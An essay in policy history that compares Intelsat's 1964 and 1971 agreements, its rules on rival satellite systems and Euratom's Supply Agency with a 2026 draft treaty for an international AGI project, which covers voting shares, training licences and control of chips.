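The interim agreement began as an American draft. Comsat's leaders and American officials took it to London, Paris, Bonn and Rome before the Rome meeting of February 1964, according to *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*.

An interim agreement let the United States postpone the hardest questions. Forethought reports that the United States was in a hurry partly because plans to greatly expand transatlantic cable capacity by 1966 could have taken the satellites' customers. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. Since both sides expected the American advantage to shrink, American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

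The 1964 agreement put some limits on what could replace it. The new terms had to keep the aim of a single global system, admit any member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and let every member contribute to general policy. The partners had obtained a negotiation, but these principles left open who would manage the system and how many votes the United States would keep. Because the interim terms applied until new ones replaced them, Comsat would keep its position for as long as the talks lasted.

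### What the members wanted

The United States made its proposal, *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), more than a year before the committee's report was due. Its one real concession was to give up its guaranteed majority by tying each member's share to its actual use of the satellites, recalculated every year. It would also accept a 50% limit on any member's vote.

The rest of the proposal protected Comsat. Every substantive decision would need two-thirds of the votes, so a member with more than a third could block anything. Comsat would remain manager under a contract that members would review periodically. It could have vetoed its own replacement twice, first when the governing body voted on whether to propose the change, and again when an assembly of all members voted on whether to approve it, which would require a majority that held two-thirds of the investment shares.

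In its position papers of February 1969, the United States still wanted Comsat to remain manager "for the foreseeable future". But the background papers listed for that position include a Federal Communications Commission draft, dated 31 January, entitled "Manager - Fall Back Position". Some officials were evidently preparing to give way before the conference opened.

Comsat also opposed making Intelsat a legal person. Its lawyers warned that the change might cost the company several million dollars a year in lost tax deductions. They recognised that the partners' reasons were political, since a body that could sign its own contracts would depend less on Comsat.

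Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the other members wanted an international organisation instead of one that the United States dominated. They also wanted the organisation's own staff to take over from Comsat quickly. The Europeans wanted the right to launch regional satellites outside Intelsat, which the United States had hoped to avoid. Washburn found France the most difficult delegation, though it never threatened to withhold its signature.

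Developing countries wanted more say over policy and purchasing. The United States had kept them out of the talks in 1964, but by 1969 many had joined Intelsat and could take part. The INTELSAT Conference's *Committee I* (1969) shows that Algeria, India, Mexico and Nigeria sat with Britain, Switzerland and the United States on the group that arranged the agenda for structure and voting. On industrial work, the American proposal offered each state a chance to take part "to the extent of its capability", which was worth more to France than to Nigeria.

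### Twenty-seven months of talks

Leonard Marks, President Johnson's choice to lead the American delegation, thought one conference would be enough. The conference met in Washington from 24 February to 21 March 1969 and settled little beyond its agenda and procedures. A preparatory committee then met three times that year to reduce the number of competing proposals. William Scranton, a former governor of Pennsylvania, replaced Marks but agreed to serve only until December, and President Nixon assured him that the talks would be over by then.

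At a second conference in February and March 1970, Japan and Australia proposed a package of compromises. Washburn remembered this breakthrough happening in May, but Forethought places it at the conference, which fits better because a working group began drafting from the package in May. The group met three times that year. The final conference opened on 14 April 1971, and changes to the parts still in dispute needed a two-thirds majority. A second, smaller package settled the remaining arguments by 20 May.

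Governments began signing in August 1971, and two-thirds of the members had signed by December 1972. The new terms did not need every member's signature. William English, a Comsat lawyer, had argued in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II* (1969) that they could take effect without every existing member if those that stayed out received a fair financial settlement.

### Comsat's gradual exit

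The 1971 agreement set dates for ending Comsat's management of Intelsat. Comsat received a six-year contract, which ran from the day the agreement took effect until February 1979. At first, a Secretary General handled finance and administration. This official could watch Comsat negotiate major contracts but could not take part or supervise the company. A Director General with authority over Comsat had to take office by the end of 1976. Within five years of the agreement taking effect, the members had to decide how to organise the permanent staff.

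Even then, Intelsat's Director General had to contract out technical and operational work "to the maximum extent practicable". Washburn took this to mean that Comsat would keep a role for a long time, although the clause does not name a company and allows contractors of various nationalities.

American industry gave up less than Comsat did. The new terms dropped the rule that, when bids were comparable, work went to members' firms in proportion to their quotas. Intelsat now had to invite bids from all countries and choose the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If several bids were equally good, it had to choose in a way that encouraged worldwide competition, which helped foreign firms only when they could already match the Americans.

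### Four bodies instead of one committee

Many small members had no seat on the interim committee, but the 1971 agreement created two bodies to which every member belonged. The Assembly of Parties, made up of governments, normally met every two years. It discussed general policy, confirmed the Director General and decided on amendments to the treaty. The Meeting of Signatories, made up of the investors, met every year. It set general rules on charges, earth stations and the allocation of capacity, but only on the recommendation of the Board of Governors. The treaty gives each signatory one vote in this meeting, although Forethought describes the votes as weighted by use. In both bodies, decisions of substance needed the support of two-thirds of the members voting.

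The Board kept control of satellites, budgets and contracts, and the executive, led first by a Secretary General and later by a Director General, reported to it. The Board was to have about twenty governors, each representing a large investor or a group of smaller ones. Up to five more governors could represent groups of at least five members from the same region, regardless of how much they had invested. Five small countries, each holding the minimum share of 0.05%, could therefore get a governor with 0.25% of Intelsat's capital.

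A governor's share of the vote depended on the member's use of international services. Domestic traffic counted mainly when it crossed the high seas or another country, as American calls to Hawaii did. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors, which helped the smallest most in proportion to their size. If one governor on a Board of 25 represented a member entitled to 50%, the excess ten points would give each of the other 24 about 0.4 points, raising a governor with 1% to about 1.4%.

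| | Interim terms, 1964 | American proposal, 1967–69 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member's vote | 61% at first, never below half | According to use, up to 50% | According to use, up to 40% |
| Can it pass a decision alone? | Ordinary business only | No | No |
| Can it block a decision alone? | Yes | Yes, with more than a third of the votes | No; it needs at least three other governors |
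| Manager | Comsat | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, under a Director General for the last years |
| Bodies open to all members | None | An assembly, with a double majority | An Assembly and a Meeting of Signatories, with one vote each |
| Legal personality | No | No | Yes |

### What 40% could block

The Board had to try for unanimity. If it failed, a substantive proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. The table shows how this worked on a Board of 25 whose largest member had 40% of the votes.

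| Governors in favour | Their share of the votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The largest and two others with 30% | 70% | Fails: only three governors |
| The largest and three others with 26% | 66% | Fails: just under two-thirds |
| The largest and three others with 27% | 67% | Passes |
| Everyone except the largest | 60% | Passes: 24 governors |
| Everyone except the largest and two others | Under 60% | Passes: 22 governors |
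| Everyone except the largest and three others | Under 60% | Fails: 21 governors |

The United States now needed 44% of the other members' voting share, or 26.7 of their 60 percentage points, to pass a proposal by votes. In 1964 it had needed about a third of their votes for the most important decisions and none for ordinary business.

The United States lost less of its power to block. With 40% of the votes, it could keep any proposal from reaching two-thirds, so the others could defeat it only if nearly all of them voted for the proposal. Three allies were enough to prevent that, even if they were governors for small regional groups with hardly any capital. Abstentions also helped the United States, because the rule counted votes in favour against the whole Board. Once its share fell below a third, its allies would also need enough votes to make up the difference.

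The rule was harder on the other large members. Any three of them, such as Britain, France and West Germany, needed a fourth governor to block a proposal, even if they held more than a third of the votes, because the remaining governors could otherwise pass it by headcount.

### Why the United States gave way

Comsat could have held on to the interim terms by prolonging the talks. Washburn thought its chairman, James McCormack, took the new terms as a personal defeat. Washburn's interviewer said that the senior State Department official U. Alexis Johnson had written in his memoir that it was unclear until the last moment whether Comsat would sign. Washburn did not remember any such doubt. He thought most of Comsat's managers accepted that an organisation with so many members had to become more international.

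They also expected the American share to fall. American use of the satellites was growing, but other countries' combined use was growing faster. During the talks the United States had more than half of the ownership and use, so a 40% limit would reduce its votes at first, but by less as its share declined. A smaller investment share also meant a smaller contribution to capital.

The American lead in rockets had not shrunk nearly as much. Europe did not have its own launcher for communications satellites until 1979, and France and West Germany used an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in 1974. The partners could not yet have built a full rival to Intelsat, but they mattered to the United States because they supplied much of the traffic and because Washington wanted their help elsewhere.

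The US government had more to gain from its allies than Comsat did, and it controlled the negotiation. Nixon, for example, wanted European money for the space programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings. In October 1970 the State Department gave the Europeans preliminary assurances that they could buy American launches if they contributed substantially. Comsat's president objected, fearing that American rockets would launch competitors to Intelsat. Johnson replied in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* (1971), trying to reconcile "a strong INTELSAT arrangement" with European cooperation in space. Comsat sat on the US delegation with the State Department and the Federal Communications Commission, and disputes that they could not settle went to Johnson or, once, to the White House.

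The United States kept its word, though it had promised only to negotiate on certain principles. Its first proposal would have satisfied much of that promise while leaving Comsat with a veto and the manager's job. The partners won the rest by bargaining when Washington wanted several things from them and did not expect to keep its majority.

### An interim clause for AGI

MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI project, in Forethought's 2026 proposal, also begins with interim terms. Members would agree on definitive terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. One of MacAskill's aims is to avoid locking in major decisions, and an interim treaty should let governments start the project without first agreeing on how to run a world with AGI.

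The clause is weaker than Intelsat's. The 1964 agreement specified who would write a report, who would call the conference and what principles would bind it, but the draft does none of this. The draft also starts the five years with an event that members could dispute. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether a system counted as AGI, but the draft doesn't say who would appoint the committee. A leading state that liked the interim terms could argue for years that people still did some tasks more cheaply than the system.

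The draft also has no provision for a missed deadline. If the interim terms continue, the United States keeps 52% of the equity and benefits from delay. If they lapse, the project loses its legal basis while half of its compute is in the United States. Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block new terms proposed as an amendment.

Intelsat also had delays but reached an agreement because the American share of traffic was falling. The same could happen in AI, where Chinese developers already release models close to the frontier. If others keep catching up, American leaders may accept a smaller vote in exchange for money, chips and legitimacy. An interim clause would then suit both sides, as it did in 1964.

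But the leader's advantage could grow instead. MacAskill describes a scenario where American leaders believe that AI methods could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that pace, five years would be a very long time to wait. Forethought's earlier study of Intelsat suggests that if the United States expected its dominance to grow, it might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Or it might readily promise to give up influence later, because it would expect its partners to be too weak to enforce the promise.

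The allies' leverage as suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines would probably shrink over the same period. Forethought acknowledges that the United States could stop depending on the allies once it owned enough chips or had its own chip industry. The Europeans of 1964 had good reason to postpone negotiating permanent terms, because their bargaining position would improve with time. Allies that expect the American lead to grow should settle the permanent terms before they supply the chips.

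MacAskill proposes two safeguards against the United States taking over. Leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, which could be decrypted only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would help most before the model was in wide use. Computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, so once the founders had approved its use, keeping it safe would depend on security at the data centres. A kill switch could stop those machines but could not recover a copy already taken elsewhere.

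The fixed dates in Intelsat's 1971 agreement are a better model than the 1964 promise. Comsat's contract as manager had a set end date, and its term ended on schedule in 1979. An AI treaty could state that the American vote falls from 52% to 40% in a given year unless members agree otherwise. The United States would then have to bargain to keep its majority, rather than its partners having to bargain to end it. A state that controlled the only AGI could still ignore the date, so the reduction would have to come while the partners' chips still give them leverage.

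## Limiting members' rival systems

The 1971 agreement committed Intelsat's members to the aim of a "single global commercial telecommunications satellite system". Its Article XIV let a member set up or use a separate system after consulting the others, whose advice was not binding. This compromise settled the European demand for regional satellites. The Treaty of Almelo was stricter, forbidding Urenco's founders to exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership.

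### What members had to show

A government had to consult Intelsat before it, or anyone under its jurisdiction, built, bought or used a separate satellite system. The government had to show different things for different services, according to the agreement's text in the United Nations Treaty Series.

| Planned use of the separate satellites | Who gave findings | What the findings covered |
|---|---|---|
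| Public services within one country | Board of Governors | Technical compatibility with Intelsat |
| International public services | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility, "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, and direct links among all members |
| Specialised services, such as weather observation or navigation | Assembly of Parties, advised by the Board | Technical compatibility |
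| National security only | Nobody | Nothing |

Technical compatibility meant mainly that the new satellites would not interfere with Intelsat's radio signals or orbital positions. The condition about direct links was meant to prevent separate systems whose users could not reach each other through Intelsat. The agreement defined many terms, but not significant economic harm.

The Assembly had six months to give its findings "in the form of recommendations". Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, reports that Intelsat, the US government and the companies hoping to compete with Intelsat all agreed that the findings were not legally binding. Intelsat held that a member had to consider them in good faith and explain any decision to go ahead regardless.

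Under the agreement, arbitrators could issue binding rulings on disputes, and the Assembly could expel a member that failed to meet an obligation. But a member that consulted properly and then ignored the advice had arguably met its obligation. Two Washington lawyers, Rein and Frank (1989), took a stricter view in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*. They argued that a government could breach the opening paragraph of Article XIV, which obliges members to act in keeping with the aims of the agreement, by authorising too much competing capacity. Even on their reading, expelling the United States would have hurt Intelsat more than most rivals could, and Schwartz calls the idea self-destructive.

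### Would Intelsat have carried the traffic?

A member proposing a separate system had to say when it would start, what services it would offer and where, who would take part, and how much traffic it would carry and for how long. The member also had to prove that the system would do no significant harm. Intelsat's Director General analysed the proposal and reported to the Board, which advised the Assembly.

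The main question was whether Intelsat would otherwise have carried the traffic. In 1979 twenty-two countries proposed a European regional system, which Eutelsat later operated. The Board found that, because distances were short and Europe already had good ground networks, it would probably not have made economic sense to send the traffic through Intelsat or any other satellite. It made a similar finding for Arabsat, the system of the Arab League states, which Intelsat approved in 1980. Indonesia's Palapa satellites passed partly because technical obstacles made the countries concerned unlikely to use Intelsat for the same calls.

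Services that Intelsat planned but did not yet offer were harder to judge. When the Europeans wanted to add digital services for businesses in 1982, the Board reasoned that they would be developing, at their own risk, a new market from which Intelsat might later benefit. The Assembly could also limit how long a system ran or what it carried, and a member had to consult again before exceeding those limits.

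In 1980, Intelsat even gave Algeria, one of its members, approval to use the Soviet system Intersputnik for telephone calls and television. The Soviet Union had set up Intersputnik in 1971, but it remained small, partly because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic.

By 1989 Intelsat had never disapproved a system under the economic test, according to Rein and Frank. That could mean the test was too easy, or that members dropped or changed proposals they expected to fail. The reasoning in the European and Arab cases seems sound. But Intelsat judged each proposal separately, and a series of harmless systems could together leave it with much less room to grow.

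### Rockets and regulators

For most of Intelsat's first two decades, American policy protected it from rival systems better than Article XIV did. The United States controlled the rockets. In 1965 the Johnson administration issued National Security Action Memorandum 338, which Forethought describes as prohibiting the launch of non-Intelsat communications satellites in the United States, and it reissued the directive in 1967. A European government that wanted its own system therefore depended for launches on the United States, Intelsat's largest owner.

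An American rocket launched Symphonie, a regional satellite built by France and West Germany, in 1974, so Washington was by then willing to make exceptions to its launch restrictions. Five years later Europe launched its own rocket, Ariane. This sequence is consistent with the view that American launch policy pushed Europe into building Ariane, since a supplier that had refused on commercial grounds could do so again. But it doesn't show how much that policy influenced the governments that paid for the rocket, to which the State Department had offered launches in 1970 on certain conditions. Once Ariane was available, the United States could no longer decide which Western satellites reached orbit. Intelsat relied increasingly on Ariane after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

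The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also protected Intelsat by regulating American telephone companies. Under a policy called balanced loading, AT&T had to activate one satellite circuit for each undersea cable circuit it wanted to use. Companies needed the FCC's approval to lay new cables too, and in 1977 it rejected the initial proposal for TAT-7, a transatlantic cable.

American law could restrict competition with Intelsat more tightly than Intelsat's own members did. In 1981 the State Department advised the FCC to let domestic satellites carry traffic to neighbouring countries only if Intelsat could not provide the service or using it would be clearly uneconomical or impractical. The company Teleport International later wanted to serve Jamaica with an American domestic satellite. Intelsat's Assembly approved the plan in 1987 and the FCC authorised it, but an American appeals court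 set the authorisation aside in 1988. The FCC had judged Intelsat uneconomical merely because it cost more, and the court held that American policy was meant to protect Intelsat from price competition.

### The American rivals of 1984

That policy was already weakening when the court ruled. In 1983 and 1984 five American companies asked the FCC for permission to run international satellites. Four wanted to connect the United States with Europe. The fifth, PanAmSat, applied in May 1984 to serve routes mainly between the eastern United States and Latin America. The companies offered private networks for large firms, television relays and fast data links, which customers could use with small, cheap dishes.

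Two of the applicants, Orion and Cygnus, tried to avoid the economic test. They planned to sell or lease capacity to individual companies, so they argued that their services were not public and only had to be technically compatible. The State Department's legal adviser disagreed. The agreement's definition of public services included leased circuits, and the adviser thought that letting a large class of rivals ignore economic harm would defeat the agreement's purpose.

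On 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required international satellites separate from Intelsat. His administration required the new systems to sell their capacity or lease it long-term, and barred them from connecting to the public switched network, which carried ordinary telephone calls. The FCC conditionally authorised separate systems in July 1985, and Congress endorsed the policy that year with the same limits.

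The administration supported its case with a 1985 White Paper, which estimated that the limits would shield 90% of Intelsat's revenue from direct competition. The other 10% would be open to competition, but Intelsat could keep some of those customers, and new services might attract others. If Intelsat did lose a tenth of its traffic and its costs stayed the same, it would have to spread those costs over the remaining nine-tenths, raising its charges by about 11%.

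Whether an 11% rise is significant harm is a matter of judgement, and the FCC set a very high threshold. It would be concerned only if someone showed that Intelsat's "very existence" at a minimal level of service was at risk. That is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article XIV, because a business can suffer significant harm long before it is in danger of closing. But the US government was now judging the harm done by its own companies, and an unfavourable finding from the Assembly would not have bound it.

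### Averaged prices, cables and privatisation

The members had a reason for limiting competition besides protecting their investment. Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same type of use, on busy and quiet routes alike. Schwartz explains that it set these rates by dividing its total costs by use. Heavy users therefore helped keep down the price that poor countries with little traffic paid to reach the rest of the world.

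An example with invented figures shows why averaged prices left Intelsat vulnerable to rivals. Suppose it has 80 circuits on busy routes that cost $1 each and 20 on quiet routes that cost $3 each. To cover its total costs of $140 with a single price, it has to charge $1.40 per circuit. A rival that serves only the busy routes can charge $1.20 and still make a profit. If Intelsat matches that price, it has to do so on every route, so it takes in $120 and loses $20. If it keeps its price and loses half of the busy circuits, its average cost rises to at least $1.67.

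Forethought credits Intelsat with a near-monopoly in international satellites for over a decade, during which it reached every continent. That reach was arguably a success for countries on low-traffic routes. But rockets and American regulation contributed more to the monopoly than Article XIV, which only took effect in 1973. The monopoly also had a drawback for customers. The FCC thought that the requirement to treat everyone alike tied Intelsat to less efficient technology for its largest users.

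Cables hurt Intelsat more than rival satellites did, and Article XIV did not cover them because it applied only to "space segment facilities", meaning satellites and the equipment that controls them. In 1984 the FCC approved an Atlantic cable with far more capacity than forecasters expected anyone to need. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened in 1988, the same year the FCC gave up balanced loading. In the 1990s Intelsat lost calls between fixed points to fibre-optic cables and turned to other services, especially in regions without such cables.

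The members could have tried to extend the article to cables, but an amendment needed ratification by either two-thirds of the states, together holding two-thirds of the investment shares, or 85% of the states, whatever their shares. Many of the member governments owned or regulated telephone companies that wanted the new cables.

Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to lower its prices, and the rule on equal rates meant that poor countries paid less too. Forethought gives this as one reason why rich members stopped supporting Intelsat, the other being that the United States had much less need to win friends through satellites after the Cold War. In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to New Skies, a new Dutch company that was to compete with it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

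The remaining treaty organisation, now called ITSO, has 149 member states, according to its *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026). It no longer protects a satellite operator from competition. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) describes the narrower task of protecting the members' interest in certain radio frequencies and orbital positions if the company gives them up, goes bankrupt or uses them in ways the agreement does not allow.

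### A ban on training outside the project

MacAskill's 2026 plan for a joint AGI project, published by Forethought, would limit its members much more tightly than Article XIV did, but how tightly is unclear because the plan gives different versions of the rule. In the summary, members would ban all frontier training runs outside the project, while a later passage mentions only frontier models for AI research and development. The draft treaty is milder still, and would let members train models above 10^27 operations if the project approved and could check that the model was not meaningfully gaining the ability to automate AI research.

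The draft therefore describes a licence that members would need before training, which is closer to Article XIV than a complete ban would be. The purpose is different, though. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly, at least briefly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, hold back harmful uses and keep the weights secure. Other users or the members could make up the revenue Intelsat lost to a rival satellite system, but no payment would undo the release of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

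The test for AI should not consider the project's revenue. The project would sell access to its models and pay profits to its members, who would also vote on whether a competitor could train its own model. If members could refuse on economic grounds, the competitor would suspect a commercial motive even when the danger was real. The people who assess the danger should not hold equity in the project, and they should publish as much of their reasoning as they safely can.

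The test for radio interference is a better starting point. Intelsat's Board studied each planned system in detail and met its designers to solve any problems before reporting. Evaluators could work with an AI developer in a similar way, for example by agreeing on security measures or on points during training at which they would test the model. But engineers could calculate a satellite's interference from its design before it was built, whereas nobody can yet reliably predict from a training plan everything the finished model will be able to do. Approval would therefore have to be provisional, and the evaluators would need the power to stop a training run.

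Several other parts of the procedure would still be useful:

- Members had to come to Intelsat before they built or used anything. An AI developer should likewise apply before training starts, when stopping is cheapest.
- The proposer had to supply the information and prove its case. A developer knows far more about its plans than the other members do, so it should carry the same burden.
- A system that outgrew its approved limits needed a new consultation. Developers often keep training a model after its first release, and each major extension could require another review.
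- The Assembly had a deadline. Six months would be a long delay in AI, but some limit would stop members from blocking a competitor by doing nothing. If the deadline passed, the application could go to an independent panel, with no training until the panel decided.

Intelsat assessed members' rival systems by asking whether it would otherwise have carried their traffic, and this test led it to approve one system after another. The equivalent test for AI would be whether a new model adds to the danger from existing models. A developer could often answer that it adds very little, especially once models close to the frontier are freely available. Evaluators would need to consider all the models approved so far together, including how many organisations would have to keep their weights secure.

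The scope of the rule could also become outdated, as the scope of Intelsat's rule did with cables. A limit of 10^27 operations would not cover a developer that reached the same capability with a tenth of the computation. The draft improves on Article XIV by letting the project change the threshold without amending the treaty. Copying Intelsat's national security exemption would be dangerous, because a member could describe almost any frontier model as a defence project.

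Enforcement is weakest against the United States, the member most likely to have a rival developer. Under the draft, a country outside the project that trained a large model without permission would lose access to the project's models, its share of the profits and all AI-related trade, but there is no penalty for a member that does the same. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could approve an American company's training run, or block enforcement if the run went ahead without approval. The other members' kill switches would not stop the run if the company used its own data centres.

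National law could make up for some of this. The American court in the Jamaica case could overrule the FCC because Congress had written support for Intelsat into a statute, and Intelsat's approval of a competitor did not change that. If members had to put the training limit into their own law before joining, an American court could enforce it against an American company even if the project would not. Congress could repeal the law, as it could have repealed the Satellite Act, but only by an open vote.

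## Controlling a scarce input through a common agency

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, so governments that want to limit training could control who gets them. Euratom's founders took this approach to nuclear fuel. They wrote the 1957 supply rules partly with a uranium shortage in mind, and gave one agency the right to buy the material and share it out. The Supply Agency dates from 1960 and has a staff of 17, according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*.

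### Option, contracts and equal access

Chapter VI of the treaty gives the Agency its powers, which cover ores, "source materials" such as natural uranium, and "special fissile materials", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.

The right of option gives the Agency first claim on what producers in the member states make. If the Agency turns down an offer of ore, the producer can process the ore but must then offer the Agency the result. To sell abroad instead, the producer needs the Commission's permission and can't give a foreign buyer better terms than it offered the Agency.

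The Agency's exclusive right to conclude supply contracts matters more in practice because it also covers imports. The EU now imports all the fresh uranium it needs, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*, so the Agency has little domestic uranium to claim.

The principle of equal access limits how the Agency can use both powers. Chapter VI prohibits any practice meant to give some users a privileged position, and the Commission can reset prices that have this effect. The Agency must meet every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it. It can choose the country of origin of imported uranium, but only if the user gets terms at least as good as those in its order.

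Chapter VIII deals separately with ownership. The Community owns the special fissile material in its territory, with some exceptions, but lawful holders have an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and the treaty's other rules. They also keep any gain and bear any loss in its value. A utility therefore treats its fuel much as an ordinary owner would. Ownership mainly strengthened the Community's legal position, including towards the United States as its supplier.

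### One purchase of uranium

Suppose a Dutch utility wants 100 tonnes of natural uranium from Canada. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The utility tells the Agency how much it wants, in what form, from where, for what use, when and at what price. Producers tell the Agency what they can supply.
2. The Agency informs all potential users of the offers and the total demand, and sets a deadline for orders.
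3. After the deadline it announces its terms. If the offer covers 300 tonnes and users have ordered 400, each gets three-quarters of its order, so the Dutch utility gets 75 tonnes.
4. The Agency concludes the contract. It may ask the utility to pay part of the price in advance.
5. If the Agency can't deliver within a reasonable time, or only at an excessive price, the utility can apply to the Commission for the right to buy directly from abroad. That right lasts a year, and the Commission has a month to object to any contract.
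6. The utility has the uranium enriched. The treaty treats enrichment as a service when the material returns to its owner, so the utility and the plant make their own contract and notify the Agency.
7. The enriched uranium becomes the Community's property, and the utility uses it as fuel.

The sixth step leaves a large gap because enrichment, the part of the fuel cycle with the fewest suppliers, is a service. The Agency signs contracts for material but only checks and acknowledges notifications of services, according to World Nuclear News' *Euratom Supply Agency marks diamond anniversary*.

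### Eight days to object

The expected shortage of uranium did not last. In May 1960, about three years after the founders signed the treaty, a regulation introduced a simpler procedure for natural uranium. Users chose their own suppliers, negotiated within general conditions set by the Agency and sent it the contract. If the Agency did not object within eight days, it counted as having concluded the contract. The Agency acknowledged that year that the procedure was mainly meant to avoid balancing supply against demand when the market made this unnecessary.

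The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) describes a disagreement between France and the Commission over whether the Euratom Supply Agency's control over contracts had any practical effect. France claimed that the Agency had never used its remaining power to reject a contract. The Commission replied that users were not entirely free, since a contract that bypassed the Agency's procedure was void. The judgment does not mention any contract that the Agency had rejected.

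Enriched uranium had the opposite problem, a single seller, the United States. The American AEC wanted to know the user and the intended use for each purchase, and France said this prevented the Agency from combining users' orders. France also complained that the Agency had let users sign contracts for 20 to 25 years, which quickly exhausted the amount the United States had promised. The Commission thought buying through one agency strengthened Europe's position against a monopoly, and that Europe had obtained good terms. France and the Commission could both be right, since the United States had political reasons to offer good terms whether or not the Agency bargained well.

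### France's claim that the rules had expired

Article 76 of the treaty let the Council of member governments confirm Chapter VI after seven years. If it did not, the Council was supposed to adopt new rules unanimously. The seven years ended on 31 December 1964, and the Council did neither.

France concluded that the chapter had lapsed. Its atomic energy commission, the CEA, bought enriched uranium from West Germany and plutonium from Canada and Italy, and supplied Italy with about two tonnes of enriched uranium, all without going through the Agency. The Commission discovered the deals mainly through inquiries in 1968 and took France to court in March 1971.

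France reasonably complained that the other members bought fuel wherever it was cheapest. It had built its own enrichment plant to avoid depending on the United States, and it thought the Agency should prefer Community producers when prices were equal. France also argued that the Commission could hardly enforce rules that the Commission itself had stopped applying.

The Court rejected this on 14 December 1971. It held that powers states had transferred to the Community could not return to them unless the treaty expressly said so. The old rules therefore stayed in force until the Council replaced them. The judges accepted that the Agency's work had not produced a market price for special fissile materials, but found that it had helped users in different countries get equal access to American supplies. They also held that a power remained binding even if a change in the market made it less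 necessary. They dismissed only the complaint that France had failed to submit annual reports on uranium mining.

The Agency thus kept powers it had barely used. Keeping them was valuable because new powers would have required every government's consent, and the member with the strongest nuclear industry objected most.

### Russian fuel since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made uranium a security matter again. The EU has restricted Russian oil and gas but not nuclear fuel. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says the Agency looked more closely at contracts exposed to geopolitical risk and negotiated over specific terms more often. The Agency dealt with 259 contracts, amendments and notifications in 2024, 17% more than the year before. It also discouraged utilities from using suppliers it considered high-risk.

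The clearest progress has been in fuel for VVERs, the Russian-designed reactors in several EU countries. By the end of 2025, every EU operator of a VVER had a contract with a non-Russian supplier, according to World Nuclear News. The Agency had followed manufacturers' plans for alternative fuel and monitored how long each plant could run on its stored fuel. It deserves only part of the credit, because manufacturers had to develop the alternative fuel and operators had to buy it.

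Supplies of uranium and enrichment have changed less. The table uses Agency figures reported by World Nuclear News, S&P Global (*EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise*, 2026) and the newsletter vaee (*The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*).

| Russian supply to the EU | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, tonnes | 3,419 | 2,185 | 2,346 |
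| Share of natural uranium | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| Enrichment, million units of separative work | – | 2.45 | 2.74 |
| Share of enrichment | – | 23.6% | 22.6% |

Russia supplied about 12% more enrichment in 2025, and its share fell only because plants in the EU delivered much more. Imports of Russian enriched uranium rose again in the first four months of 2026, to €163.5 million from €20.7 million a year earlier, but analysts told S&P Global that a few large deliveries could explain the increase.

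The Agency's exclusive right to conclude contracts could have a much greater effect. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards ending Russian energy imports* (May 2025) included restrictions on contracts that the Agency co-signs. World Nuclear News' *EU seeks to end all energy imports from Russia* reported that the Commission intended to act in June and to restrict new contracts with Russian suppliers from a certain date. If the Agency then withheld its signature, a utility could not lawfully buy fuel from those suppliers.

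*EU's uncertain stance on Russian nuclear fuel holds back investments* (Abnett and Crellin, Reuters) reports that the Commission had still not made the proposal in August 2026. EU officials told Reuters there was little support for a ban, which Slovakia, Hungary and France would probably oppose. France bought 39% of its imported enriched uranium from Russia in 2025. Boris Schucht, Urenco's chief executive, said the uncertainty was holding back investment in Europe because cheap Russian supplies could return and undercut new plants. Urenco would profit from a ban, but its reluctance to build without one is understandable.

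The war therefore increased the Agency's influence, but only to a limited extent. It gave utilities more reason to follow the Agency's advice and the Agency more reason to question their contracts. But the Agency could still use its strongest power only if governments agreed, and the countries that relied most on Russian fuel had the most to lose from this. Without a formal ban, the Agency also has to reconcile any refusal with its duty to meet users' orders.

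### How chips differ from uranium

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, controls trade in dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses. Each of these goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Governments could therefore let companies buy the latest chips only if they accept regulation.

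Belfield is comparing chips with nuclear equipment and materials, though, rather than with reactor fuel. Fuel supply is also fairly concentrated, with four countries providing over 83% of the EU's natural uranium in 2025. The Agency was weak when supply was most concentrated, under the American monopoly on enriched uranium, because the monopolist was outside the Community. Concentration gives power to whoever has authority over the few suppliers. A compute agency that included the United States and the Netherlands could influence Nvidia and ASML, while an agency made up only of buyers would have to accept Nvidia's terms, much as Euratom accepted the AEC's.

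| | Nuclear fuel | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| What an agency would count | Tonnes of uranium, degree of enrichment, separative work | Chips by model and location, and how long users rent them |
| Who produces it | Mining companies and a few enrichers | A few chip designers, TSMC as the main manufacturer, and the owners of data centres |
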